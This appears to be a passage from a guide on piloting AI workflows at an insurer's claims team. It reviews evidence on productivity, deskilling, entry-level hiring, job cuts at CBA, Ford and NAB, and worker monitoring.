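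A large company can assign whole teams or offices at random. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that mostly large, well-resourced firms do this because it is so expensive, so smaller workplaces go unstudied. The paper proposes testing roll-outs on simulated employees first. A simulation might help an employer choose what to pilot, but it can't replace timing the insurer's own handlers.

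A *staggered start* suits a team of twelve better. The handlers draw lots to form three groups of four, and the groups start the new workflow one after another until everyone has it.

| Weeks | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Old workflow | Old workflow | Old workflow |
| 5–8 | New | Old | Old |
| 9–12 | New | New | Old |
| 13–20 | New | New | New |

The groups have to receive a similar mix of claims. They also have to handle their own exceptions, or at least record who does. If group A passes its difficult cases to group C, group A gets faster and group C gets slower, and both changes make the AI look more helpful than it is.

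The length of the pilot depends on what the insurer wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repairs from 2% to 4%, it needs roughly 1,140 claims under each workflow. Four handlers get through that many in about three and a half weeks, but the insurer will need more claims if some handlers make many more mistakes than others. Repairs also surface late, so somebody should follow the pilot's claims for a couple of months after it ends.

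### Agreeing the measures and the rules

The handlers should help choose the measures before the pilot starts, partly because they know how each one could go wrong. For example, "claims closed per hour" rewards a quick refusal. They also need to know who will see the results. If managers use the pilot to rank individuals, handlers will probably rush their checks or stop reporting exceptions, and the insurer will learn less about the workflow.

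Output counts need particular caution. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 online participants to make advertisements with either a human partner or an AI agent. People working with AI produced 50% more ads per worker. Their ads had better text but worse images, and resembled each other more. When the researchers ran the ads on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. An employer that counted only ads would have missed these differences in quality and variety, and the similar performance. The number of times people open the AI tool is an even weaker measure, because people can use a tool often without getting much value from it.

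The group that approved the project then writes down what each result will lead to, and signs and dates the rules before anyone has seen any results. For the insurer, they might look like this:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The full count saves at least 10%, no more than 3% of claims need repair, and no measure of job quality has clearly worsened | Expand |
| The new workflow saves time but misses one of the other limits | Change the design and test it for another eight weeks |
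| The new workflow saves nothing even after a change, or causes serious harm, such as leaving somebody in an unsafe home | Stop |

In the worked example, the insurer saves 15% of staff time after counting the complaints team's time, but 4% of claims need repair. Under these rules, it shouldn't expand yet. It could find out which kinds of claims account for most of the repairs and have handlers assess those themselves before they see the AI's answer.

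Without written rules, people can easily explain away a bad result by saying that handlers were still learning or that the next version of the software will fix the problem. Either may be true, so the rules allow one change and another test.

### Measuring the quality of the job

A redesign can save time by making people work harder, so measures of job quality belong beside the measures of output. Four of them cover most of what the handlers are likely to care about:

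- **Autonomy.** Can a handler choose the order and method of her work, and overrule the AI without trouble?
- **Pace.** How often does she have to work very fast, and does the software set the speed?
- **Workload.** Does she have enough time for her claims, and how many of them are difficult or distressing?
- **Stress.** How often does she finish the day exhausted, or worry about work at home?

The insurer should look at autonomy and workload together, as Karasek did in his research on strain. It can use the free 35-question survey that Britain's Health and Safety Executive publishes on the causes of stress at work, including demands and control. The handlers could answer it during the baseline, midway and at the end.

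In a group of four, one person's bad month can shift the average a lot, so the results should cover the whole team. As with the mapping, somebody outside the department should do the interviews and keep the answers. Team totals for overtime, missed breaks and transfer requests can help confirm what people say.

Pilots often measure job satisfaction instead of autonomy and pace of work. But a claims handler may like an assistant that writes her letters and still have less control over her claims. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) assessed its trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, on task efficiency, job satisfaction and quality of work, but not on autonomy or pace. Users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale than comparable non-users did.

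### What workplace trials have found

Productivity gains tend to shrink as experiments get closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research up to September 2025, reports gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, unlike the water-damage claims that take up most of a handler's day.

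Most of the large trials used models from 2023 to early 2025, which are now far out of date. Current systems make fewer mistakes on many tasks and can do much longer pieces of work alone, so an employer shouldn't expect the old percentages, whether gains or losses, to hold. The trials are more useful for showing how people reacted to the tools and what researchers had to measure to detect those reactions.

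Alibaba's trial has the strongest design for a team like the insurer's. It covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job and about 2.56 million chats over four weeks in early 2024. Agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, and their ratings rose slightly, by 0.042 points out of five. But customers came back about the same problem within three days as often as before, so the service was solving about the same number of problems.

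Quality also fell among the best agents, which the average didn't show. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into five groups by their earlier ratings. The weakest group gained most, while the top group received lower ratings with the assistant and more of its customers had to return. These agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used AI. The researchers think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. The insurer should therefore compare each handler with her own baseline, and shouldn't require its most experienced people to use a tool that makes their work worse.

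The largest trial across different companies used software logs instead of people's estimates. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomly gave Copilot to about half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months between 2023 and 2024. Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, but no less time in meetings. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but they need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a 2026 update of the paper found that email time fell by 1.4 hours a week, or 12%, in the second half of the trial, and that users also worked less outside regular hours, which is a real benefit for them. However, three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and the logs don't measure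 the quality of the emails.

British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot relied on staff's own reports. The best-known figure, 26 minutes saved a day, comes from the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which gave licences to 20,000 staff in late 2024. The Department for Work and Pensions then ran a trial with a comparison group. The tax authority, HMRC, went further and allocated licences at random, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

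| Trial | Who got Copilot | How analysts adjusted the answers | Self-reported saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | 20,000 staff in 12 organisations | No comparison group | 26 minutes |
| DWP | 3,549 volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues | Compared users with 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes |
| HMRC | 3,000 staff chosen at random | Corrected for uneven use and for who answered the survey | About 12 minutes |

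Savings were smaller in the studies with stricter methods, but the departments also do different work, so method may not explain all of the difference. The lower figures seem plausible. Email time in Microsoft's trial fell by about 16 minutes a day, a measurement that doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

Time savings of this size haven't shown up in pay or working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could strongly affect, including office clerks, accountants and teachers, and linked their answers to official records. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, earnings and recorded hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for comparable non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains.

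The earnings and hours data come from official registers rather than self-reports, but they end in December 2024. They are good evidence about the first two years of chatbots and provide little evidence about AI agents. The tools may still have saved time that people filled with other work.

### Testing the procedure as well as the tool

The same software can produce very different results depending on how an employer tells people to work. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Each pair of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company, with Copilot available to everyone. Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The rest had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript.

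The pairs who chose their own method scored an average of 15.6 out of 22, against 10.7 for those told to follow a prescribed one. Only 4% of the free pairs failed to produce a document, compared with 27% of the others. Of the 62 pairs whose compliance with the procedure the researchers could classify, 23 couldn't follow it at all because they never managed to meet. Yet employees' ratings of their own productivity and confidence in the result did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a pilot based only on staff's own assessments would have missed the problem.

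The experiment has serious weaknesses. All the free pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. The AI model that graded the documents gave longer ones higher scores, and the free pairs wrote more. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. The researchers, all Microsoft employees, estimate that afternoon tiredness had too small an effect to explain the rest, but they can't exclude other differences between the sessions, such as a bad connection.

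Other kinds of structure may still help. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that giving people conceptual maps while they studied a technical subject made their results less uneven. A map helps people organise their thinking, whereas Gap's procedure dictated when they met and who wrote the draft. If the insurer wants to prescribe a sequence of steps, it should pilot that sequence against a version in which handlers decide when to use AI.

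### Where the saved time goes

Most Danish chatbot users seem to have put the time they saved back into work. Of these users, 85% told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent it on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the extra work came from the chatbots. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI where employers promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where employers did not. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of AI output or whether it complied with the rules.

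This can amount to *work intensification*, in which people do more, or more demanding, work in the same hours. Official records of hours don't show it. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months observing an American technology company with about 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company didn't require employees to use AI, but those who did worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, and Microsoft's trial found less work outside regular hours, so the effect probably depends on the workplace. The insurer can extend its promise about targets to the pilot, but handlers may still speed up on their own, which is a good reason to measure pace.

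The extra work also reaches people who don't use AI. In Denmark, 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot at work reported that chatbots had created new work for them. Among teachers the figure was 10%, largely because they had to monitor pupils' use of AI. Ranganathan and Ye also saw engineers spend time correcting code that colleagues in other roles had written with AI.

*Workslop* is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. In 2025, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues surveyed 1,150 American office workers for *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. About 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. Recipients may remember the worst cases best, and BetterUp, the coaching company that ran the survey with researchers at Stanford, sells services to employers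 worried about such problems. Still, a sender may truthfully report saving time while someone else loses more time than the sender saved.

Managers may not be able to trace the problem. In the Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* from its Copilot trial, 61% of managers said they couldn't confidently identify Copilot's output. The insurer could ask the complaints team, the loss adjusters and the finance department to log how long they spend clarifying or correcting what the claims team sends them, for two weeks before the pilot and two weeks during it. It should multiply any increase by the number of people affected, because a vague summary that takes ten readers an extra five minutes each cancels a 50-minute saving.

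### How a pilot can mislead

Volunteers usually like new technology more than their colleagues do, and they may be better at using it. The British Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences in late 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers. Only about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, and 32% filled in the diaries. Even with this favourable group, the department found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that some tasks took longer with the assistant. People also did some tasks only because the tool existed, and such work can feel productive even when it isn't useful.

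Honest and careful people also misjudge their own speed. In 2025 the evaluation group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks and allowed AI on a random half of them. With AI they took 19% longer, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown no longer applies. People may still be just as bad at estimating time, though, and the insurer can check by timing a sample of claims.

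Users who enjoy a tool and expect to lose it have another reason to be generous when estimating how much time it saves. DWP asked staff how much time Copilot saved them and whether they wanted to keep it when their licences were due to run out, and 77% were extremely interested in an extension.

Novelty can distort a pilot's results in either direction. In Microsoft's trial, 55% of workers with access used Copilot in the first week, but weekly use later settled at about 37%, so a two-week pilot would have measured mostly curiosity. At Alibaba, use grew over the four weeks as agents got used to the assistant, so a very short trial would have missed some of its effect. The insurer's last group has eight weeks with the new workflow, and it would be sensible to report the first two weeks separately.

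The hardest problem to fix in a pilot is a decision made before the results are in. Alibaba launched its assistant to all agents the day after its experiment ended. The researchers counted repeat contacts within three days of a chat, and customers who chatted on the last day still had most of that time left. The company therefore couldn't have known the full results, including the decline among its best agents, when it went ahead.

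Public bodies are under similar pressure. In a statement to the UK Parliament (2025), a minister said that the cross-government Copilot trial had used a "robust methodology", although DWP later noted that it relied on self-reports and had no formal comparison group. Computer Weekly reports that HMRC has bought 32,000 licences and planned for 50,000 in 2026, though it's unclear whether it had its own trial's modest results by then. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) describes a still larger roll-out, after a 30,000-person trial reported savings of 43 minutes a day, more than three times HMRC's figure. Doctors and tax officials do different work, but a difference that large would justify a randomised comparison before anyone based staffing plans on the reported savings.

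Handlers can test the insurer's intentions by asking which result would make it stop, and whether the contract would allow it to. If the directors have already counted the savings in next year's budget, they should call the project a staged rollout instead of a pilot. Handlers can still help find faults, but nobody should ask them to fill in twenty weeks of surveys about a decision already made.

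## Protecting skills, entry-level jobs and workers whose tasks disappear

A twenty-week pilot can show whether the insurer's new workflow saves time, but it is too short to show whether the insurer will still have good claims handlers in five years. Trainees used to start with intake and small payments, but AI now does most of both. People still handle damage estimates, fraud cases and refusals, which trainees can't do yet.

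Wu and colleagues expect this to be common. AI suits tasks that are frequent, follow a set procedure and are easy to check. Beginners learn on the same tasks because there are plenty of them and a senior colleague can quickly spot a mistake. A trainee who has handled three hundred small insurance claims knows roughly what an ordinary leak costs, so she can spot an unusual estimate. If AI handles all three hundred, she won't have that knowledge when she starts on difficult claims.

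### Evidence of deskilling

*Deskilling* means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine now does the work that builds or maintains it. The clearest evidence about learners at work comes from a randomised experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published at Anthropic in January 2026. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. In a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, that half averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other half. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

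Scores varied with how programmers used the assistant. Those who left the writing or debugging to it typically scored below 40%, while those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these habits, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more.

The experiment also lasted about an hour, so it can't show what happens over months of work. And a programmer with a good AI agent may never need to know that library in detail. This second objection is stronger now because agents write far more code unaided than they did at the time of the experiment, but it is weak wherever someone still has to check the code and take responsibility for it.

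A larger experiment in schools suggests that a tool's design affects whether it harms learning. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, then 17% worse in an exam where nobody had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely removed the harm, though its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

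The evidence about experienced workers is weaker. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible polyps. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% during the three months after.

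This was an observational study, and the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Because such tools usually raise detection in trials, something besides lost skill probably lowered the rate, and the six-point fall may overstate the effect of AI. Three months also seems a short time to forget a skill practised thousands of times. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, a habit they could perhaps drop faster than they could relearn a skill.

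Some of the engineers Anthropic surveyed in 2025 said they now asked Claude questions before going to colleagues, and had fewer chances to mentor or be mentored. Even if an employer keeps practice tasks for trainees, the trainees can still lose the conversations in which senior colleagues explained those tasks.

### Less hiring, few layoffs

At the 58 companies in Anthropic's interview study, AI has reduced hiring much more than it has caused layoffs. In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) reports that only two companies described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that were hiring less expected to grow without the extra staff they once would have needed, and about a third of the reductions came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. Ten companies had hired more, mainly to roll out AI tools.

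Companies that avoid layoffs may still take work away from contractors. According to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interviews, nine companies cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal adds that many of the affected contractors were offshore, and none of them would appear in a count of domestic layoffs.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce found that junior people fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. About a third of machine-learning managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI. But the company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of junior technical employees would have doubled even as their share fell.

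Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement. AI may not be the whole reason, since a famous, fast-growing company can choose from many experienced candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, and that Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market, possibly as soon as November.

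Singapore's official figures are less alarming. Among firms that had adopted AI, 18.9% had redesigned roles and 6.2% had reduced headcount. Vacancies in entry-level professional, managerial and technical jobs were almost unchanged, at 32,500 in December 2025 and 32,800 in March 2026. But the percentages count firms, so a bank that cuts 500 jobs counts the same as a shop that cuts one, and a firm that grows without hiring hasn't reduced its headcount. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that such snapshots can't show the long-term effect on careers.

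Studies of AI's effect on young workers disagree less than they seem to. In a November 2025 version of their paper, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used records from a large American payroll company and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16% relative to less exposed occupations. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory used an American household survey and found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. However, they found that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant drop. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours.

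These studies measure different things. A graduate who can't find a programming job may work in a café or go back to university, and unemployment figures count neither. Switzer, an Australian business website, notes that the lower rate of job starts may have harmless explanations, such as young people staying in the jobs they have. The household survey includes few 22-year-olds who change jobs in any given month, so its estimates are imprecise. The Danish study surveyed people who already had jobs, and its records end in 2024.

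Entry-level hiring in exposed occupations has probably fallen, but it is much less clear how much of the fall AI caused. Interest rates rose and the technology industry's hiring boom ended at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford researchers removed some of these influences by comparing workers within the same firms, but, as Neely notes, they did not establish how much of the fall was due to AI either.

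An employer can work out its own exposure without settling that question. Suppose the insurer loses one experienced handler a year, needs four years to train a replacement, and sees half its trainees leave before then. It has to hire two trainees a year to keep the same number of experienced handlers. If it hires none for three years, it still has replacements for the first four years, because earlier trainees are finishing their training, and the saved salaries look like pure profit. In years five to seven, it has nobody ready to replace the handlers who leave.

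A company could try to recruit trained handlers from competitors, but that works only while competitors keep training them. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the training to others. Neely gives the example of a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could query the database with AI. Juniors had learned to question the results by writing and defending those queries. The executives may not notice the loss of that training until they need a senior analyst.

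### How the Commonwealth Bank misjudged 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them, all in customer service, with AI. A new "voice bot" was already answering callers, and the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro.

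The staff who answered the phones had a different impression. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to members, describes rising call volumes, overtime and team leaders taking calls. The union says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about the number of calls, so the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank withdrew the 45 job cuts in August, a few days before the next hearing. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months. The bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose between staying, moving to another role and leaving with a payment.

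The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. The bot may have handled 2,000 a week while something else raised the total by more than that. Staffing depends on how many calls are left for people and how long they last, so the number the bot answers isn't enough to show how many workers are needed. The saving looks small for 45 jobs. If each person spends 30 hours a week on the phone, the 2,000 calls would have to last about 40 minutes each to fill their time. The bank didn't publish its calculation, so it may have counted other savings too.

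The mistake became known because employees could see the queue and had a union that could go to a tribunal. Without the union, they would have known just as much, but the 45 would probably have lost their jobs.

The bank still cut jobs elsewhere after the reversal. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports the union's count of more than 1,000 jobs cut in 2026, not all of them because of AI. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected have moved to other roles, and it has announced a A$90 million programme to build employees' skills.

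In June 2026 Charles Poon, who leads Ford's vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly assumed that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would produce high-quality vehicles. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems. Ford took on about 350 experienced engineers over three years. Some were new to the company, although headlines described them all as rehired.

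*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford wants the engineers to mentor younger staff as well as improve its use of AI. Ford has since topped the market research firm JD Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). The engineers may have helped, but carmakers trying to fix their quality change many things at once.

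### What the insurer can do for the people affected

The insurer starts by listing every role in which the new workflow changes more than, say, a fifth of the working week. The list should include trainees, agency staff and the outsourced call centre, as well as posts the insurer has left vacant or no longer plans to advertise. Otherwise the insurer could report no job losses while closing the only way into the occupation.

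It then reserves some work for beginners. Each of two trainees might handle ten simple claims a week from start to finish without AI. If a claim takes a trainee 40 minutes this way and would take about 16 in the new workflow, the practice adds four hours of work a week per trainee, or eight in all. In the pilot's worked example, the insurer saved only about 12 hours a week after paying for the software, so practice would use up two-thirds of that saving. Managers will be tempted to drop it in the first busy month unless it is in the budget from the start.

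Trainees can also learn from AI's work. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews now has junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, which restores some of the lost conversation between them. But Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that reading a finished answer teaches less than working towards one. The trainee could write her own estimate first, compare it with the AI's and ask a senior handler about the difference.

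Everyone whose work changes needs paid training before the launch. Twenty hours for each of the twelve handlers would take 240 of the 600 hours that the insurer set aside for mapping, training and meetings. Handlers should spend most of that time on old claims, including some that AI got wrong. If the training comes after the launch, they will make their first mistakes on live claims while carrying a full caseload.

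Some jobs will still shrink too far to keep. Suppose an assistant spends most of her week registering claims. The insurer can offer her a specific post in the complaints team, eight weeks to try it, and her old salary for two years if the new post pays less. Losing a job can lower a worker's earnings for years. In a study of Pennsylvania in the 1980s, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms still earned about 25% less some six years later. One drawback of pay protection is that two people in the complaints team may earn different salaries for the same work. If the assistant doesn't want to deal with complaints, she should be able to leave with the same payment as anyone else made redundant.

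The insurer also has to say what employees will get from the savings. In this example, four hours a week are left after the trainees' practice, or 20 minutes for each handler, which is hardly enough to negotiate over. But a rule agreed now will matter more if a better model doubles the savings next year. The insurer could promise that a third of any net time saved will go to the team as smaller caseloads or time off.

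Anthropic's study suggests that technology employers share the gains by giving workers stock. Stock can be worth a lot at a fast-growing company but is probably worth much less at an ordinary insurer. Contractors and people who were never hired would get none. Stock also gives employees a stake in the profits but no more control over their work.

Finally, a manager at the insurer should tell each person face to face what will change, when, and what the insurer is offering, early enough for them to take the training or look for another job. This step went badly at National Australia Bank (NAB), which announced 2,500 job cuts in October 2026, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026). The Finance Sector Union says an automated email later revealed successful applications for voluntary redundancy to more than 400 staff before managers had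 told them. The bank blamed a date entered by mistake.

After protests, NAB postponed forced redundancies until 27 January 2027, extended consultation and promised better retraining, according to *Workers force NAB back-off* (2026), an article in The Guardian, the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper. NAB still intends to cut 2,500 jobs.

### Whether employers should redesign a role before cutting it

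*Elevate Before You Eliminate* (2026), a position paper with funding from a joint laboratory of Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University, proposes a presumption against "AI-attributed layoffs", meaning job cuts that an employer justifies by AI's efficiency or makes to pay for AI. The employer could overcome the presumption by showing that it had seriously tried to redesign the role, train staff during paid hours, move them to other work without loss of pay, keep junior posts and consult staff. An employer that cut jobs to pay for AI would also have to disclose this and say what alternatives it had considered.

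The argument starts from the fact that a job contains more than the tasks AI can do. Let *R* be the hours of routine work that AI frees, and *N* the hours of more demanding work that the redesigned role gains, such as exceptions, coordination and entirely new tasks. The paper defines two quantities:

- elevation space = the smaller of *R* and *N*
- displacement pressure = *R* − *N*, or zero if *N* is larger

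Suppose AI frees 100 hours a week in a customer-service department and creates 60 hours of harder work. The elevation space is 60 hours and the displacement pressure is 40. If the company then lets staff settle complaints they used to pass to a manager, this might add 25 hours of work and reduce the pressure to 15. An employer that calculates only once, with the old job description, will therefore overestimate its surplus staff.

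The weak point is *N*, which includes oversight. A dull job checking AI's output all day therefore reduces displacement pressure as much as an interesting job does. The paper recommends weighting hours by their value where possible, but the employer would usually choose the weights.

Employers can reply that all this costs money. Suppose the insurer keeps a surplus employee for six months while it tries to redesign her role, at £30 an hour for 35 hours a week. That comes to £27,300, or about £13,700 after subtracting the value of her work if half of it is useful. If replacing her later would cost £30,000, the insurer can expect to save money by waiting, even at the lower figure, only if there is at least a 46% chance that it will need her after all. These figures are invented, but they show why a profit-seeking employer might not wait. The rest of the case for waiting depends on harm to other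 people, such as her lost earnings and worse service for claimants.

The second reply is that competitors won't wait. *Elevate Before You Eliminate* answers that companies which cut too quickly lose knowledge they need, as Ford did, and that competition can push every firm to automate more than is good for the economy. The point about competition is a better argument for a law or an industry-wide agreement than for one company's restraint. If firms are in such a race, a company that holds back alone may lose business to the others and end up cutting the same jobs later. The paper accepts that some narrow, standardised jobs have little room for redesign, and says employers should then offer severance and help finding work.

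A presumption of this kind would also be easy to avoid. In 2025, employers cited AI as a reason for 54,836 announced American job cuts, less than 5% of the total counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers would probably cite AI less often if doing so meant more paperwork. The presumption would be harder to avoid if it applied to any large cut in a department that had recently introduced AI, whatever reason the employer gave.

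Even then, the presumption wouldn't cover most of what the companies in Anthropic's interviews described, because they rarely dismissed anyone and mostly just stopped hiring. A presumption that also protected beginners would require an employer to explain why it was leaving a trainee post empty. That would be a much larger demand, since employers leave posts empty for many ordinary reasons. The insurer could start by publishing each year how many entry-level posts it filled, how many it left empty, and who is responsible for training the next group of handlers.

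## Monitoring workers and measuring their use of AI

The insurer will monitor the next handlers it trains more closely than earlier ones, because almost every safeguard in the new workflow produces data about the people in it. The insurer times handlers' checks to see whether they are really checking, and counts how often they override the AI to detect when it gets worse. Although nobody set out to monitor the handlers, within a year the insurer will have a far more detailed record of twelve people's work than before.

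| Data | Use in running the system safely | Use in rating a person |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened, changed or paid a claim | Tracing a fraud or a wrong payment | Counting claims per hour |
| Prompts to the AI | Finding out why it gave a bad answer | Judging who asks foolish questions |
| Time between an answer and its approval | Spotting checks too quick to be real | Ranking handlers by speed |
| Override rate | Noticing that the AI has got worse | Picking out people who "resist AI" |
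| Planted errors caught | Measuring whether review works | Scoring each handler's vigilance |

### How a safety log becomes a score

The log has to include names, because an investigator looking into a wrong payment must be able to ask the handler what was on her screen. An analyst then uses the log to make a weekly chart of the team's checking times, and somebody adds a filter by name to see who needs training. In December, a manager with twelve appraisals to write opens the chart. The handlers have not been consulted about being rated by their checking times, because nobody ever decided to rate them that way.

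Scores made this way are often meaningless. Suppose each of the twelve handlers catches 60% of planted errors on average and gets five in a quarter. By luck alone, about four will catch two or fewer and about four will catch four or five, so the manager will see a top third and a bottom third in a team of equally careful people. Override rates also mislead, because a handler who takes the complicated claims, where the AI is wrong more often, should override it more often.

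Using the data to rate people also distorts it. If handlers learn that overrides count against them, they will override the AI less often, and the insurer may mistake the lower override rate for an improvement in the AI.

### How common monitoring is

Algorithmic management was widespread before most employers had AI agents. The best international figures come from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD asked them which of 15 kinds of tool their firms used, from shift-planning software to performance leaderboards. The main results are in its policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The figures on communications come from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC,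 which represents trade unions at the OECD.

| Share of firms with tools that | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Monitor conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% | 8% |

American firms are about nine times as likely as European ones to monitor communications. Data protection law and works councils probably explain part of the difference, though the OECD suggests that the attitudes of firms and workers may also discourage use of the more intrusive tools.

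The definition is broad enough to include a firm that only uses software to draw up shifts, and some of the tools need no AI. The American figure therefore doesn't mean that software monitors 90% of American workers. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports a survey of more than 18,000 American workers by Gallup and its research partners. In it, 42% said that their employer or clients used technology to monitor details of their performance, 40% said that nobody did, and 17% didn't know, which makes it hard for them to contest any score they are given.

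In the OECD survey, 60% of the managers who used the tools said their own decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), then logic they couldn't understand and inadequate protection of workers' health (27% each).

Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the tools, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. But a firm with only guidelines counts towards that figure, and the OECD calls for more research on whether the measures work. About 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but TUAC points out that these firms mainly consulted managers.

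In an American survey, workers under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unsafe pace and more injuries, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024). This is a correlation, and it may arise because employers monitor most heavily in jobs that were already fast and dangerous, such as warehouse work.

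### Usage targets and leaderboards

Some employers now measure how much their staff use AI. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that some workplaces require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use.

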